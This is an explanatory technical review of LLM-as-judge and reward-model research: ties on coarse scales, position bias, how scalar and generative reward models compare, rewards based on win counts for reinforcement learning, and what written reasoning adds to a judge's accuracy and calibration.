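A judge may tie two answers because it cannot distinguish them, or because the scoring method does not capture the difference. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tested this with GPT-5 on 7,000 pairs of chatbot answers. GPT-5 tied 59.8% of the pairs when it scored each answer separately from 0 to 100, but only 3.9% when it compared the two directly. In 3,662 pairs, the scores tied but the reference labels favoured one answer. When GPT-5 compared these answers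 directly, it picked one in nearly every pair and agreed with the reference on 78.5%. So it could usually distinguish the answers, but scoring them separately had hidden the difference.

### A finer scale

The obvious remedy is a scale with more steps. In November 2026, Subramanian had four judges score 16 answers to each of 300 requests and checked how often the top-scoring answer was correct. On average, about half of the answers to a request were correct. Unlike Huang and colleagues, Subramanian gave partial credit when answers tied for the top score, in proportion to the share that were correct.

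| Judge | Answers sharing the top score, 1–6 scale | Correct, 1–6 scale | Answers sharing the top score, 1–100 scale | Correct, 1–100 scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 14.0 of 16 | 50.8% | 2.3 of 16 | 76.2% |
| GPT-5.6 without reasoning | 14.6 | 50.0% | 3.7 | 78.1% |
| GPT-5.6 with reasoning | 12.4 | 57.9% | 3.0 | 87.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with reasoning | 10.2 | 67.3% | 1.9 | 90.7% |

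A random pick would have been correct 47.5% of the time, so two of these judges were hardly any use on the coarse scale. The same models did far better on the 1–100 scale, but the prompt for that scale also told the judges to use the whole range so that different answers would get different scores.

That instruction may matter a good deal, because other judges left most of a fine scale unused. GPT-5 used about 20 different values in Landesberg's main experiment. In *The Format is the Filter* (Gondara, Novikova and colleagues, 2026), three newer open models scored 15,406 fairly short answers in several formats. On the 0–100 scale, they used at most 37 of the 101 scores, and between 75% and nearly 100% of the scores they gave were multiples of five.

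Gondara and colleagues convert this into an effective number of levels:

effective levels = 1 / Σp²,

where p is the share of answers that receive a given score and the sum runs over all scores. Σp² is the chance that two randomly chosen answers get the same score. If that chance is 0.143, as it was for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the scale works like one with seven equally used levels. Across the three judges, the 0–100 scale was worth 7 to 10 levels and the 1–5 scale 3 to 4. The top score was still tied for 40% to 47% of requests on the fine scale, compared with 60% to 66% on the 1–5 scale and 77% to 78% when judges could only accept or reject.

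Some common measures of agreement hide this problem. Suppose the correct order of three answers is A, B, C, and a judge accepts A and B but rejects C. It has ordered two of the three pairs correctly and tied the third. Kendall's τₐ, a measure of agreement between rankings, divides by the total number of pairs and gives 2/3. The variant τ_b adjusts for ties and gives 0.82. But a program that has to pick one answer would pick A only half the time. In Gondara and colleagues' data, accept-or-reject had the highest τ_b of the five formats for two of the three judges, although it produced the most ties at the top.

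It is less certain that ties do much harm when the scores are used to select training data. Gondara and colleagues trained 66 small models on data selected either by DeepSeek, using different formats, or by simpler rules. At the largest selection size, data from every format usually beat a random selection, but no format reliably beat another. The experiment was too small to rule out moderate differences between formats. Returning one answer to a user is different, because a random choice between a good answer and a bad one affects that user directly.

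### Choosing among several answers

Showing a judge all the answers at once avoids most ties but brings back order effects. Gondara and colleagues also ran tournaments in which a judge compared every pair of answers, always showing the earlier-listed answer first. Among sets of four, Nemotron, one of the three judges, chose the first-listed answer 67.5% of the time, and DeepSeek chose the last-listed one 44.6% of the time. Without a position effect, each figure would be about 25%.

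Choosing among several answers is also harder than choosing between two. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) found that judges of AI research agents were less accurate when they had to pick the one verified run from a set with four to seven flawed ones. Some of the drop occurs because each added run is another chance to err. If a judge prefers the good run to any one flawed run 90% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will prefer the good run to all of four flawed ones only 66% of the time.

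Judges trained to compare pairs often fail before accuracy becomes an issue. Huang and colleagues tested three of them on the sets of four:

| Trained judge | Invalid when scoring each answer | Invalid when choosing among four |
|---|---|---|
| RISE-Judge, 32B | 46.7% | 23.3% |
| Selene-1-Mini, 8B | 71.2% | 7.9% |
| Skywork-Critic, 8B | 73.9% | 68.8% |

Huang and colleagues attribute this to the models overfitting to the output format for pairs, which leaves them unable to follow instructions for another one. Selene's overall score was 25.6% when it rated answers separately and 57.3% when it chose among them, not far below GPT-4o's 60.9%. Before relying on such a judge for best-of-N selection, a developer could test it in that format or break the task into pairs.

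General-purpose judges also fail this way, but less often. In Subramanian's test with 16 answers, 221 of the 4,800 replies from Claude Haiku 5.5 (about 4.6%) contained no readable score. An answer without a readable score could not win, however good it was.

### Longer outputs with expert labels

Two studies of creative writing give conflicting evidence about which kind of model judges long answers better. In *RMGAP* (2026), a generative model that judged one answer at a time scored 41.8% on reasoning and 33.0% on writing, while a scalar Skywork model scored 65.9% and 67.7%. The paper suggests that length explains the generative model's lower score on writing, since the writing answers were the longest, at 1,454 tokens on average. But writing and reasoning differ in much more than length. In *Beyond Correctness* (2025), scalar models were right 52.7% of the time, and generative models that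 reason before judging were right 81.8% of the time.

Chen, Dong and colleagues (June 2026) examined length more directly in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, using newer generative judges, including GPT-5.2, GLM-5.1 and Kimi-K2.6. Their six data sets have labels from people, most of them experts, and the outputs average about 9,250 tokens. They didn't test scalar models. For four of the judges, they split each data set into quarters by output length and compared the accuracy in each.

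| Data set | Median output length | Accuracy as outputs get longer |
|---|---|---|
| Research reports, RealDeepResearch | 9,610 tokens | Generally falls |
| Research reports, DeepResearch Bench | 9,605 | Highest in the second-shortest quarter |
| Scientific surveys | 35,949 | Generally falls |
| Checking a final answer | 1,693 | Generally falls |
| Creative writing | 2,179 | Doesn't fall, and rises for some judges |
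| Medical reviews | 4,516 | No clear pattern |

The two sets of research reports have nearly the same median length, but accuracy follows a different pattern in each. Accuracy also falls when judges check final answers, even though that set has the shortest outputs. Length evidently matters in some tasks, but no single length threshold explains where judges begin to fail.

Unlike in the planted-error test, each quarter in this analysis contains different outputs, so something other than length may cause a decline. For example, each survey topic has four surveys. One comes from a simple baseline system that wrote about 2,200 tokens on average, while the other systems averaged between 23,000 and 47,000. The pairs with the shortest average length will therefore mostly include the baseline. If its surveys were usually the worst, those pairs were also the easiest to judge, and accuracy would fall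 with length even if judges had no trouble with long texts.

Accuracy averaged only 56.4% across 32 combinations of judge and prompt. The best combination, Qwen3-Max with reference material, reached 67.4%. Chen and colleagues compare these figures with 50% for random guessing, but they also marked judges wrong for reasons other than preferring the worse output. They counted a tied score as wrong unless the experts had also tied the two outputs. They also counted safety refusals and prompts too long for the judge as wrong.

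Giving judges a rubric raised their average accuracy on the DeepResearch Bench reports from 54.8% to 70.8%, even though the reports were no shorter. On medical reviews and the content of surveys, however, rubrics lowered accuracy. Some errors came from scoring broad coverage as if it were substance. In one case, a user asked how to choose the direction of an electric field in a chemistry simulation when the molecule's orientation was uncertain. The 12,000-token reply discussed software and background at length but spent only a few sentences on the question. Qwen3-Max gave the reply 9.26, while the human score was 5.87.

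The order of the answers also affected the judgements. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which had only a slight position bias on news summaries, changed its preference on 62.0% of the creative-writing pairs when the two pieces swapped places, compared with 10.6% for Kimi-K2.6. Their average accuracies were similar, at 58.4% for DeepSeek and 55.9% for Kimi. But if ties and invalid replies were rare, DeepSeek was right in both orders on only about 27% of pairs, and Kimi on about 51%.

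## Scalar and generative reward models trained on the same data

Scalar and generative models performed almost equally well on long answers, and a small scalar model beat much larger generative judges on long contexts. But those tests mostly compared released models, which also differ in backbone, size, training data and prompt. A fair comparison would train one base model both ways on the same preferences and test both versions the same way. Few teams have done this, and the clearest cases use models of only 3 to 8 billion parameters. In those cases, the generative model ranks answers at least as well as the scalar one, but much of its advantage disappears when the probability of its verdict is used as the reward for training another model.

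### What a leaderboard compares

The F/S-RM judge from *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* can give its verdict immediately or reason in writing first. *Beyond Length Scaling* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents Mix-GRM, a judge that adapts the form of its reasoning to the task. The table combines scores from both papers.

| Model | Kind | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | Scalar | 93.1% | 72.1% | 62.9% |
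| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | Scalar | 95.1% | 73.8% | 70.2% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Scalar | 93.7% | 82.6% | 73.4% |
| F/S-RM-Qwen3-8B, always reasoning | Generative | 91.9% | 88.2% | 72.4% |
| Mix-GRM, 8B | Generative | 91.8% | 82.7% | – |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, prompted | Generative | 95.5% | 91.4% | – |
| Gemini 3 Flash, prompted | Generative | 95.3% | 93.8% | – |

The two Skywork models are both scalar and have 8 billion parameters, but their RM-Bench scores are 10.5 points apart. The newer one is 5.6 points behind F/S-RM. Backbone and training data can evidently matter more than whether a model returns a number or a verdict.

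Skywork-Reward-V2 and F/S-RM share a backbone, Qwen3-8B, but Skywork was trained on about 20 million preference annotations and F/S-RM on 20,000 pairs. With about a thousandth of the data, F/S-RM averages 84.2% across the three benchmarks, compared with 83.2% for Skywork. However, F/S-RM uses far more computation per judgement, so the comparison shows a trade of data for computation. It doesn't show which design learns more from the same preferences.

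The scoring can differ as well. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* lists GPT-4o at 59.8% on JudgeBench. Tan and colleagues got 50.9% from GPT-4o with a plain prompt and 56.6% with a prompt that made it write its own answer first. The 59.8% is the second result averaged equally over the four subjects instead of over all 350 pairs. F/S-RM's own score covers 700 verdicts, because each pair is judged in both orders and each verdict is counted separately. Guessing would score 50% by this method but 25% under the rule that Tan and colleagues apply to generative judges.

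### The same labels for both models

In an early matched comparison from October 2024, Ye and colleagues trained their generative judge Con-J and a scalar model from Qwen2-7B-Instruct on the same human preferences. They trained and tested the models separately on each subject, using about 120,000 preference pairs for creative writing and 50,000 each for mathematics and code.

| Model | Creative writing | Mathematics | Code |
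|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar model | 69.4% | 84.8% | 69.4% |
| Con-J | 72.4% | 85.0% | 70.1% |
| Con-J, trained only to imitate correct judgements | 54.6% | 64.2% | 63.5% |

Con-J was ahead in every subject, but only the difference in writing was statistically significant. The last row shows that Con-J's lead depended on its training method. If Ye and colleagues had trained it only by imitation, which was common at the time, the scalar model would have been ahead by 15 points in writing and 21 in mathematics.

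They also tested the effect of biased training data. In one version, the team added GPT-4o's rephrasing of the correct answer to the end of that answer in some of the mathematics pairs, so that longer answers tended to be correct. In a second version, GPT-4o made correct answers more conversational and wrong ones more formal. The team varied the share of altered pairs, then tested the models on ordinary pairs and on pairs with the bias reversed.

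Con-J was more accurate than the scalar model after training on biased data, and its rationales seem to account for part of the difference. A version trained without rationales did much worse than the full version on the reversed pairs once more than 20% of the training pairs had the style bias, or more than 33% had the length bias.

Ye and colleagues offer another reason. Con-J keeps the pretrained model's output layer, while a scalar model gets a new, randomly initialized one, so Con-J may retain more of the pretrained model's knowledge. That is plausible, but they didn't test it separately. Zhou, Huang and colleagues got a similar result with Qwen2.5-7B. After ordinary training, misleading features overturned more of the scalar model's verdicts than of the generative judge's. Released models of both kinds still share many of these biases.

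### From ranking answers to rewarding them

The most informative comparison is *RRC* (August 2026), in which Wang, Zhu and colleagues trained both kinds of model from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on 40,500 preference pairs from HelpSteer3. The generative model was clearly better at ranking the answers in RM-Bench and JudgeBench. However, it had the advantage of also training on HelpSteer3's written comments, in which people assessed the answers, and it learned to write similar comments as its rationales. The scalar model was trained only on which answer people preferred.

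The team then used each model to supply the reward for training a chatbot built on Llama-3.1-8B. The chatbot wrote eight answers to every request. The scalar model scored each one. The generative model compared each one with a reference answer, also written by the chatbot, and the reward was the probability the model assigned to the new answer's label. The team repeated the experiment with reward models of 8 billion parameters.

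The table shows how well the resulting chatbots performed. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard 2 give the percentage of comparisons won against answers from an older GPT-4 model, WildBench gives a score out of 100, and MMLU-Redux and MATH-500 give accuracy on questions with known answers. "Wins" refers to a different way of using the generative model's verdicts, by counting how many comparisons each answer wins.

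| Source of the reward | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard 2 | WildBench | MMLU-Redux | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 27.4 | 6.4 | 46.6 | 55.4 | 38.8 |
| Scalar, 3B | 30.5 | 7.0 | 48.7 | 52.3 | 42.6 |
| Generative, 3B, probability | 31.4 | 7.8 | 50.2 | 52.4 | 44.8 |
| Generative, 3B, wins | 35.8 | 9.8 | 56.8 | 55.0 | 46.4 |
| Scalar, 8B | 33.2 | 7.4 | 49.8 | 52.7 | 42.0 |
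| Generative, 8B, probability | 35.8 | 7.8 | 48.3 | 51.4 | 41.2 |
| Generative, 8B, wins | 39.4 | 11.0 | 58.1 | 55.4 | 47.8 |

With probabilities as rewards, most of the generative model's advantage disappears. The 3B version still beats the scalar model on all five tests, but by at most 2.2 points. The 8B version wins on two and loses on three. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 requests, so each score has a sampling error of about 1.6 points, and the difference between 31.4 and 30.5 is too small to mean much. The generative model's rewards are about as good as the scalar model's, which is disappointing given that it ranks answers much better.

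### Why the probabilities bunch near 0 and 1

Once a judge's rationale favours A, the judge gives the verdict "A" a probability close to 1, whether A is slightly or far better. That probability therefore contains little information about the gap in quality.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues measured this on a pointwise judge they trained on HelpSteer3. The probability it gave to a good verdict was at most 0.1 in 42.3% of cases, at least 0.9 in 46.0%, and in between in only 11.7%. They call this scalar compression, and they call the wider problem with verdict probabilities after written reasoning "probability collapse". The judge in the main experiment also wrote its reasoning first, but it compared pairs, so its exact figures may differ.

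To see what this does to training, it helps to know how the rewards are used. The training method, GRPO, compares each reward with the others in its group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

A positive advantage makes the chatbot more likely to write such an answer, and a negative one makes it less likely. Suppose the chatbot writes answers A, B, C and D, ranked from best to worst, and the reference answer falls between B and C.

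| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of beating the reference | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Advantage from the probability | +1.01 | +0.99 | −0.99 | −1.01 |
| Wins against the other three answers | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Advantage from the wins | +1.34 | +0.45 | −0.45 | −1.34 |

The chatbot learns from the probabilities to prefer A and B to C and D, but it hardly learns to prefer A to B. Counting wins instead preserves the ranking of all four.

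The problem is worse when the judge prefers all four answers to the reference. Suppose their probabilities are 0.97, 0.99, 0.98 and 0.99. These small differences may be noise, but dividing by the standard deviation, which is now only 0.008, turns them into advantages of −1.51, +0.90, −0.30 and +0.90. Training then pushes the chatbot away from A, its best answer, because of a difference of 0.02.

### Rewards from counting wins

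The remedy in *RRC* is to ignore the probabilities and use only the verdicts. In one version, the judge compares every pair of answers in the group, and each answer's reward is 0.1 times its number of wins. Eight answers need 28 comparisons. In the other version, which supplied the "wins" rows in the table, the judge compares each answer with a set of anchors. The anchors are answers to the same request that a fixed model wrote before training began. An answer that beats six of its eight anchors gets a reward of 0.6.

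The two versions did about equally well. Compared with probabilities, they raised the AlpacaEval 2 score by 4.4 to 5.0 points with the 3B judge and by 2.9 to 3.6 with the 8B judge. The gains on MATH-500 are reassuring because its answers are scored against an answer key, while the AlpacaEval 2 answers were judged by GPT-5, which may share some of the reward model's preferences.

The version without anchors has to handle cycles in its pairwise verdicts. Suppose the judge prefers A to B by 7 votes to 1, B to C by 6 to 2, and C to A by 5 to 3. Each answer has one win, so all three would get the same reward and the chatbot would learn nothing from them. The method therefore looks for the order that overrules the fewest votes. The order A, B, C overrules 1 + 2 + 5 = 8 votes, while B, C, A overrules 12 and C, A, B overrules 10, so A comes first. In practice, the program uses a quick approximation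 to this search. Leaving out this step lowered the AlpacaEval 2 score by 0.6 points with the 3B judge and 1.9 with the 8B judge. However, the method forces the answers into a single order even if the cycle reflects a real conflict between qualities.

Anchors save computation only if there are few of them. With eight answers and eight anchors, the judge makes 64 comparisons instead of 28. Training was still faster with anchors, perhaps because the judge can start on each answer before the others are finished.

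| Reward with 8B models | Training time | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar | 8.2 hours | 33.2 |
| Generative, probability | 10.5 hours | 35.8 |
| Generative, every pair | 13.2 hours | 38.7 |
| Generative, anchors | 10.6 hours | 39.4 |
| Generative, anchors, eight votes each | 11.8 hours | 41.3 |

The best reward therefore took 44% more training time than the scalar one, which many developers would accept for an improvement of 8 points.

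More calls to the judge can't explain the improvement by themselves. When the team gave the probability method as many calls as the ranking method and averaged the results, the 3B judge's AlpacaEval 2 score fell from 31.4 to 30.1.

That result also suggests that bunching isn't the whole problem. Averaging the probabilities from several rationales that disagree should give values between 0 and 1 again, but this didn't help. Removing the written reasoning should also reduce the bunching, but it changed the score only from 31.4 to 32.4 with the 3B judge and from 35.8 to 35.1 with the 8B judge.

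The number of opponents may matter more. Each answer faces seven or eight others when the team counts wins, but only one reference answer in the probability method. An answer that beats six anchors out of eight is probably better than one that beats three, even if every verdict has a probability of 0.99. The team does not report averaging the probabilities over the same eight anchors, which would help to separate the two explanations. It also does not report ranking the answers by the scalar model's scores and rewarding them by rank, which would be a useful control because part of the gain might come from evenly spaced rewards.

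### Do generative judges gain more from size?

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, January 2026) reports that scalar models lead at 7 to 8 billion parameters but improve little with size, while generative judges improve a lot. The paper's own judge, RM-NLHF, learns from people's written criticisms as well as their preferences. The table gives average accuracy on seven test sets, which cover general chat, instruction following and several kinds of writing.

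| Model | Kind | 7–8B | 32B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-v0.2 | Scalar, Llama | 68.7% | – | – |
| INF-ORM | Scalar, Llama | – | – | 71.8% |
| RM-R1 | Generative, Qwen | 57.6% | 70.4% | – |
| RRM | Generative, Qwen | 59.0% | 70.1% | – |
| RM-NLHF | Generative, Qwen | 63.4% | 73.0% | – |
| The Qwen backbone, prompted | Generative | 52.1% | 66.7% | – |

(The paper gives RM-NLHF's average at 7B as 64.8%, but its seven scores average 63.4%.)

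The trained generative judges gain 9.5 to 12.8 points when scaled from 7B to 32B, while the 70B scalar model scores only 3.1 points higher than the best 8B one. But the two scalar models come from different developers, so the gap between them reflects much more than size. The scalar models also use Llama backbones, whereas the trained generative judges use versions of Qwen that DeepSeek had trained to reason.

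The last row suggests that most of the generative models' gain comes from the backbone. Before training as a judge, the 32B model beats the 7B model by 14.6 points. Training as RM-NLHF adds 11.3 points to the 7B model and 6.3 to the 32B model.

The choice of backbone may also explain the scalar lead at the small size. In a smaller experiment, Wang, Wang and colleagues trained generative judges on HelpSteer3 alone, one from the 7B Qwen model and one from an 8B Llama model that DeepSeek had trained the same way. The Llama judge scored 63.6% and the Qwen judge 55.5%. This 8.1-point gap is larger than the best small scalar model's 5.3-point lead over RM-NLHF.

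The training data differ too. RM-NLHF learned from 164,000 pairs, including training pairs from HelpSteer3 and LitBench, two of the seven test sets. The scalar models date from 2024, before either set came out, so they can't have trained on either. Excluding those two sets from the comparison cuts the 32B RM-NLHF's lead over the 70B scalar model from 1.1 points to 0.4 and widens the small scalar model's lead over the 7B RM-NLHF to 6.2.

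The difference is much smaller when the same recipe is used at two sizes. From 4 to 8 billion parameters, F/S-RM with reasoning gains 2.7 points on average across RewardBench, RM-Bench and JudgeBench, and the Skywork-V2 scalar models on the same Qwen3 backbones gain 1.8. In *RRC*, going from 3B to 8B improved the AlpacaEval 2 score by 2.7 points with the scalar reward and by 3.6 with wins against anchors. Generative judges may benefit more from size, but these results cover a narrow range of sizes, and the gains are far smaller than the jump of 10 points or more between 7B and 32B.

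### Reasoning only when the first verdict is doubtful

*Fast-Slow Thinking RM* describes F/S-RM, a reward model designed to get the accuracy of reasoning in less time. On a single GPU, the 8B version takes 0.12 seconds to give a verdict immediately and 27 seconds to reason first. It starts with a quick verdict and reasons only if that verdict looks uncertain, meaning that the probabilities of "A" and "B" are less than 0.64 apart and other tokens also receive noticeable probability.

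| Benchmark | Quick verdict only | Always reasoning | Combined | Time saved by combining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 87.5% | 91.9% | 92.0% | 44.0% |
| RM-Bench | 80.3% | 88.2% | 87.9% | 35.2% |
| JudgeBench | 65.1% | 72.4% | 73.0% | 9.5% |

The combination loses almost no accuracy, but it saves the least time on the hardest pairs. On JudgeBench, it kept the quick verdict in only 59 of 700 cases. Across the three benchmarks, it averages 19 seconds per judgement, roughly 160 times as long as a quick verdict.

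The combined model kept its quick verdict in 5,687 cases, and only 214 of those verdicts were wrong. Reasoning would have corrected 64 of them. It was more common for the quick verdict to be right and the reasoned one wrong, which happened in 860 of all 14,632 cases, and the combined model usually goes on to reason when it is in doubt.

*Fast-Slow Thinking RM* calculates that always picking the better of the two verdicts would give 90.3% on JudgeBench, and concludes that a better switching rule could gain a lot. That figure is less promising than it looks, because two judges with the same accuracies but unrelated errors would give about the same result. Both would be wrong in 9.9% of cases, compared with the 9.7% observed. Reaching 90.3% would also require a rule that picks the correct verdict every time the two disagree.

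Reasoning also doesn't explain why F/S-RM stays accurate when the wrong answer is more elaborate. On RM-Bench, its reasoning mode scored 89.5% when the correct answer was the more elaborate one and 87.4% when the wrong answer was. Its quick mode, which doesn't reason, scored 79.4% and 81.5%. An older Skywork scalar model fell from 89.0% to 46.6%. Since the quick mode's score didn't fall, the backbone or the training data must account for much of the difference between the models.

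The quick mode reads both answers in one prompt, so their order can affect its judgement. It is therefore not a scalar model, although the paper compares it to one. The paper's baselines include a system that does combine the two kinds. An 8B scalar model scores the answers, and when the scores are uncertain, the system sends the answers to DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, for a verdict. This system reached 91.6% on RewardBench and 81.9% on RM-Bench. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B did slightly better on both on its own, though it has a different backbone and was trained on far more data.

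### Which kind for which use

A generative judge is a reasonable first choice for ranking pairs if preference data are scarce and each judgement can take several seconds. In Con-J and *RRC*, generative judges did as well as or better than scalar models trained on the same labels. A developer with millions of labelled pairs can get similar accuracy from a scalar model at a small fraction of the running cost. None of these matched experiments includes a scalar model built from one of the strongest current models, so it isn't known how such a model would compare with a prompted judge like Gemini 3 Flash.

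There is less evidence on best-of-N selection, and the two tests described here compare generative judges only with one another. Wang, Wang and colleagues used the 7B RM-NLHF to run a tournament among eight answers from a small reasoning model. Accuracy rose from 62.9% to 67.6% on MATH-500 and from 77.1% to 86.0% on HumanEval+, a set of programming problems. A judge trained on the preference labels alone lowered the HumanEval+ score to 75.0%. In Zhang, Wang and colleagues' test, with ten answers per problem, Mix-GRM reached 43.2% on mathematics problems and RM-R1 reached 37.7%. These results show that a good judge improves selection and a poor one can make it worse, but a scalar model might have done just as well with one pass per answer.

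For training, the *RRC* results favour using a generative judge to compare answers and basing each answer's reward on its wins, at least with models of up to 8 billion parameters. A developer who uses the judge's verdict probabilities instead has little reason to expect better results than from a scalar model, which takes less compute to run. Wang, Wang and colleagues also avoided probabilities when they trained a chatbot with RM-NLHF, and used a double-elimination tournament among its answers to set the rewards.

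## What written reasoning adds to a verdict

A generative judge can give its verdict immediately or reason in writing first, which takes much longer. Reasoning first makes the judge much more accurate when one answer is correct and the other is wrong, but it hardly helps the judge predict how helpful people will find an answer. A judge that reasons can also reach the right verdict for the wrong reasons, which seems to matter most when developers use its verdicts to train another model.

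### Judges that answer in a single pass

Subramanian compared 14 decision models with four generative judges on 11 test sets. The generative judges were Claude Haiku 5.5 without reasoning, Claude Opus 5.5 with reasoning, and GPT-5.6 both with and without it.

Decision models write no text, but they are closer to a generative judge that has to name the winner in its first token than to a scalar reward model. They read both answers together in the pairwise tests, and they don't have to learn from preference pairs. Kev-4B's published training data, for example, contain no human preferences.

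The table includes Qwen3.5-4B, a small generative judge that Subramanian ran as a control. LLMBar tests whether answers follow instructions. On RewardBench 2, the judge picks the best of four answers, so guessing would score 25%.

| Judge | JudgeBench | LLMBar | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kev-4B, decision model | 66.6% | 71.8% | 57.3% |
| d1-ultra, decision model | 84.6% | 87.6% | 86.7% |
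| Claude Haiku 5.5 without reasoning | 70.1% | 74.2% | 76.2% |
| Qwen3.5-4B without reasoning | 65.6% | 67.3% | 72.3% |
| Qwen3.5-4B with reasoning | 84.0% | 84.7% | 85.0% |
| GPT-5.6 without reasoning | 84.4% | 87.8% | 82.7% |
| GPT-5.6 with reasoning | 93.1% | 89.6% | 87.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with reasoning | 94.7% | 91.4% | 88.5% |

Reasoning added 8.7 points to GPT-5.6's accuracy on JudgeBench, 5.1 on RewardBench 2 and 1.8 on LLMBar. Without it, GPT-5.6 was no better than d1-ultra, the strongest decision model on JudgeBench.

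Reasoning made almost no difference to how well GPT-5.6's scores matched human helpfulness ratings of 300 answers. The rank correlation was 0.431 without reasoning and 0.432 with it. Six decision models reached 0.445 to 0.498, although the margins of error overlap. Reasoning can help a judge check a calculation, but it probably helps little in predicting how a group of raters weighs detail against brevity.

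Resistance to manipulation also varied more between models than between the same model with and without reasoning. Subramanian added a note to wrong answers stating that they had passed a check. GPT-5.6 then reversed 2.3% of its correct verdicts without reasoning and 1.1% with it. Decision models reversed between 0% and 49%, and Qwen3.5-4B without reasoning reversed 77.3%.

### The same small model with and without reasoning

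The two Qwen3.5-4B rows isolate the effect of reasoning better than a comparison between different judges, because both use the same weights and grading instructions and differ in whether the model can reason before answering.

The lack of written reasoning also helps to explain why Kev-4B is weak on JudgeBench. Its developer built it from the base version of Qwen3.5-4B, and it scores about the same as Qwen3.5-4B does without reasoning. With reasoning, Qwen3.5-4B matches the score GPT-5.6 gets without it. A model of this size can therefore do well on these pairs, and Kev-4B mainly lacks the chance to work through the problem.

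Qwen3.5-4B without reasoning scored 65.6% when its probabilities were averaged over both orders of the answers, and 62.9% from a single call. The reasoning version was run in only one order, so the fair comparison is with the single call, which puts the gain from reasoning at about 21 points rather than 18. We also don't know how often the reasoning version would change its verdict if the answers were swapped.

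The reasoning was often incomplete. The model was limited to 4,000 tokens, and when it reached that limit, the program ended the reasoning and forced a verdict. This happened on 63% of JudgeBench pairs, 42% of RewardBench 2 items and 26% of LLMBar pairs. On JudgeBench, the forced verdicts were right 82.8% of the time and the unforced ones 86.0%, so even unfinished reasoning seems to help a lot. On LLMBar, the figures were 70.9% and 89.6%, perhaps because the model needs longer for harder pairs.

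The experiment can't separate the effect of the reasoning's content from the effect of the extra computation. One way to test this would be to replace the reasoning with the same number of irrelevant tokens and measure how much of the gain remains.

### Solving the problem once

A judge can rely on another model to do the reasoning. In another condition, GPT-5.6 with reasoning wrote a short reference answer to each request, and the decision models only had to decide whether an answer's conclusion agreed with it. Eleven of the 14 then scored between 90.3% and 93.4% on JudgeBench, about the same as GPT-5.6 with reasoning. Kev-4B rose from 66.6% to 88.0%.

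On questions like these, reasoning seems to help mainly by giving the judge a solution to compare the answers with. The solution can come from another model, but if it is wrong, every judge that uses it will inherit the mistake.

The method saves the most money when many answers share one request. Subramanian tested this on 180 requests, each with a single correct answer and 16 candidate answers to choose from.

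| Method | Correct answer chosen | Cost per request |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 without reasoning scores each answer | 74.4% | – |
| GPT-5.6 with reasoning scores each answer | 91.2% | $0.083 |
| Opus 5.5 with reasoning scores each answer | 94.6% | $0.131 |
| Jev compares each answer with one reference | 90.8% | $0.005 |

Reference answers work badly when a request has many good responses. On the part of RewardBench 2 that tests precise instructions, Kev-4B scored 28% with a reference answer, barely above guessing, and 50% with a checklist. If a user asks for a poem without the letter "e", seeing one good poem doesn't help a judge decide whether a different poem obeys the rule.

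### Confidence and cost

A judge is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that verdicts given at 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. The expected calibration error sorts verdicts into groups by confidence and averages the gaps:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

where n_b is the number of verdicts in group b and N is the total. If a judge is 80% confident on half its verdicts but right on only 70% of them, and perfectly calibrated on the rest, its error is 0.05. A low error doesn't make a judge accurate, because one that tossed a coin and always claimed 50% confidence would score 0. The Brier score, the average squared error of the probabilities, also rewards accuracy.

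| Judge | Calibration error | Brier score | Cost per 1,000 JudgeBench verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.019 | 0.119 | – |
| Kev-4B | 0.058 | 0.184 | $0.09 |
| Haiku 5.5 | 0.056 | 0.160 | $0.29 |
| GPT-5.6 without reasoning | 0.075 | 0.103 | $3.29 |
| GPT-5.6 with reasoning | 0.038 | 0.068 | $6.76 |
| Opus 5.5 with reasoning | 0.087 | 0.061 | $13.33 |

(Kev-4B's cost uses Jev's price, and GPT-5.6's price is an assumption.)

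Jev is the best calibrated, while the reasoning judges have the best Brier scores because they are more often right. The comparison is rough because the figures for the two reasoning judges cover about 1,500 verdicts from JudgeBench and LLMBar, while those for the other judges cover about 4,900 verdicts and include two more test sets.

Opus must have been underconfident on some of these verdicts. It got about 7% of them wrong, so if it had always claimed to be certain, its calibration error would have been about 0.07. That is the most that overconfidence alone could produce, and the actual error was 0.087.

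A well-calibrated judge can save money by passing only the pairs it is unsure of to a reasoning model. On LLMBar, Jev passed its least certain 10% of pairs to Opus, and the combination scored 90.7% at 15% of the cost of using Opus alone, which scored 91.7%. On JudgeBench, Jev had to pass 60% of pairs to Opus to reach 92.3%, compared with 94.4% for Opus alone. On RewardBench 2, Jev passed no pairs to Opus under the confidence threshold that Subramanian had chosen on a small sample, and accuracy stayed 8.5 points below Opus's.

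### Very small judges and different kinds of reasoning

An earlier comparison supports the same conclusion. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tested three small Qwen3 models with and without thinking on the four parts of RewardBench, showing each pair in both orders. It also tested other ways to improve the non-thinking judges. The last column gives each method's computation relative to the same model without thinking.

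| Judge | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, no thinking | 95.1% | 60.1% | 84.2% | 77.1% | 79.1% | 1.0 |
| 4B, seven worked examples | 94.3% | 69.4% | 91.7% | 79.2% | 83.6% | 8.2 |
| 4B, rubric | 93.2% | 68.9% | 95.3% | 78.5% | 84.0% | 1.3 |
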